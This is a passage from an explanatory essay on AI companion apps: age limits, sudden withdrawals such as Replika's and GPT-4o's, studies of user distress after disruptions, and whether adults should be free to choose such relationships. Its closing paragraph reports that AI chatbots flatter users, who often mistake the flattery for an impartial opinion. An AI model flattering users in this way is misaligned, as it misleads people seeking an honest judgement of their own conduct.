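Character.AI went further than these laws require. It faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then.

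An age limit keeps teenagers from all the harms and all the benefits of the product it covers. It does not stop them from turning to a general assistant, which is what most people who use AI for companionship already use. It also ends existing relationships, and research cited by Do and colleagues found that losing access was highly distressing for some users.

### When a companion disappears

The best-known case of sudden withdrawal came in February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority warned of risks to minors. The change affected adult subscribers far beyond Italy, and some took it as a rejection by their AI partner.

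Boles describes a study in which De Freitas and colleagues classified Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after both this change and the switch to GPT-5 in August 2025, 54,861 posts in all. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

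The reaction to GPT-5 might have been smaller because OpenAI had announced it in advance, while Replika had given no warning. But another possible explanation is that many more of Replika's users had come for intimacy. The percentages also measure posts rather than users. Angry users write more, and contented ones may avoid a forum full of complaints, so the share of negative posts can triple even if the share of unhappy users does not.

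OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and users protested under the slogan #Keep4o. In an analysis cited by Do and colleagues, Lai found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for practical tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion. Whether users had any choice also affected how they judged the change.

To look for a general pattern, Do and colleagues then compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to new limits on messages. Half had to do with safety or with rules set by regulators, app stores and other outsiders, and 11 had commercial causes. In 20 cases the company gave no adequate notice, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

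For 19 of the disruptions, the researchers had enough data to measure the reaction on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. For each of these, they fitted a model that in simplified form is:

log-odds of distress = a + bt + cx + D(θ + ψt)

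t is the number of days since the disruption, and b is the trend already under way. D is 0 before the disruption and 1 afterwards, so θ is the sudden jump and ψ is the change in the trend that follows. The term cx adjusts for changes over the same period on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. According to Boles, the study by De Freitas and colleagues compared only the periods before and after the disruption, so this adjustment is an improvement.

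After an average disruption, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal expression by 11.5%. These are changes in odds, so if 2% of posts had shown suicidal expression before, about 2.2% would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal expression is uncertain, and the true change could be zero. Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend. At that rate, the initial increase in stress would disappear after about 15 days, one day beyond the period the study measured.

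The jump was larger when a change took away something people used to keep the relationship going, such as the model itself or romantic conversation. Compared with milder changes, these changes raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% and of loneliness by a further 35%. When the company offered no practical help, the odds of loneliness rose by 49% more than when it did. This estimate is rough, with an interval from 7% to 108%, and the extra loneliness faded within about ten days.

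With only 19 events and four risk factors, the study is weak evidence about which kind of help works. For instance, it found no immediate benefit from advance notice, but in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than people who weren't, especially if they were strongly attached. The sample also leans towards controversies, because most changes were included only if users had complained about them. The software classifies posts by their words, so it might count some talk of a companion's "death" as talk of suicide.

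Even so, both studies found that people's distress rises when a company changes or removes a companion. This doesn't contradict the trial in which people became less lonely without AI. Those participants had agreed to stop, knew they could start again in two weeks and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Their experience was very different from having an AI partner changed or removed without warning.

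Companions can also disappear because the company runs out of money. Users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it shut down, and many of the 58 users in one study described the shutdown as a death. The maker of Moxie, a robot for children aged five to ten, closed after a funding round fell through, though it released software meant to keep the robots' basic functions working.

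Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December the company said that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and the service would keep running. The buyer will receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. Adults may therefore be able to keep talking to a character they confided in, but a company they did not choose will own the record of what they told it.

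### Should adults be free to choose?

On one view, protecting adults from an AI relationship they value is insulting, and if a company removes the companion for safety reasons, the grief that follows is itself a harm. Adults are free to spend every evening on model railways or stay with a disagreeable husband, and an AI companion seems no worse. The average effect on loneliness is probably small, the most strongly bonded users in the survey by Sahandi and Banks were the least lonely, and some people have nobody else. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient.

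Critics can reply that the choice is less free than it looks. Blaked expected to be bored but was in love within days, so he never decided to become attached. For some people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the wish to continue grew while the enjoyment faded. The companion is also a product that a company can alter, sell or switch off. And it may affect people who never chose it, such as the wife who felt judged by her husband's AI.

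The risks of AI companionship are a better reason to regulate companies than to forbid adults from having AI companions. Companies can warn users that they may become more attached than they expect, and can make it easy to leave. The law can require companies to give notice before switching a companion off and to let users save old conversations. A spouse who objects to the relationship has a real grievance, but spouses also object to each other's friends and hobbies, and the law rarely intervenes.

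Flattery is harder to defend as the user's choice, because it works best on people who mistake it for an objective opinion, as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often did. A man who knowingly switches on a flattering mode after a bad day has chosen flattery, but he has not chosen it if he asks whether he treated his brother fairly and mistakes a flattering answer for an impartial one.
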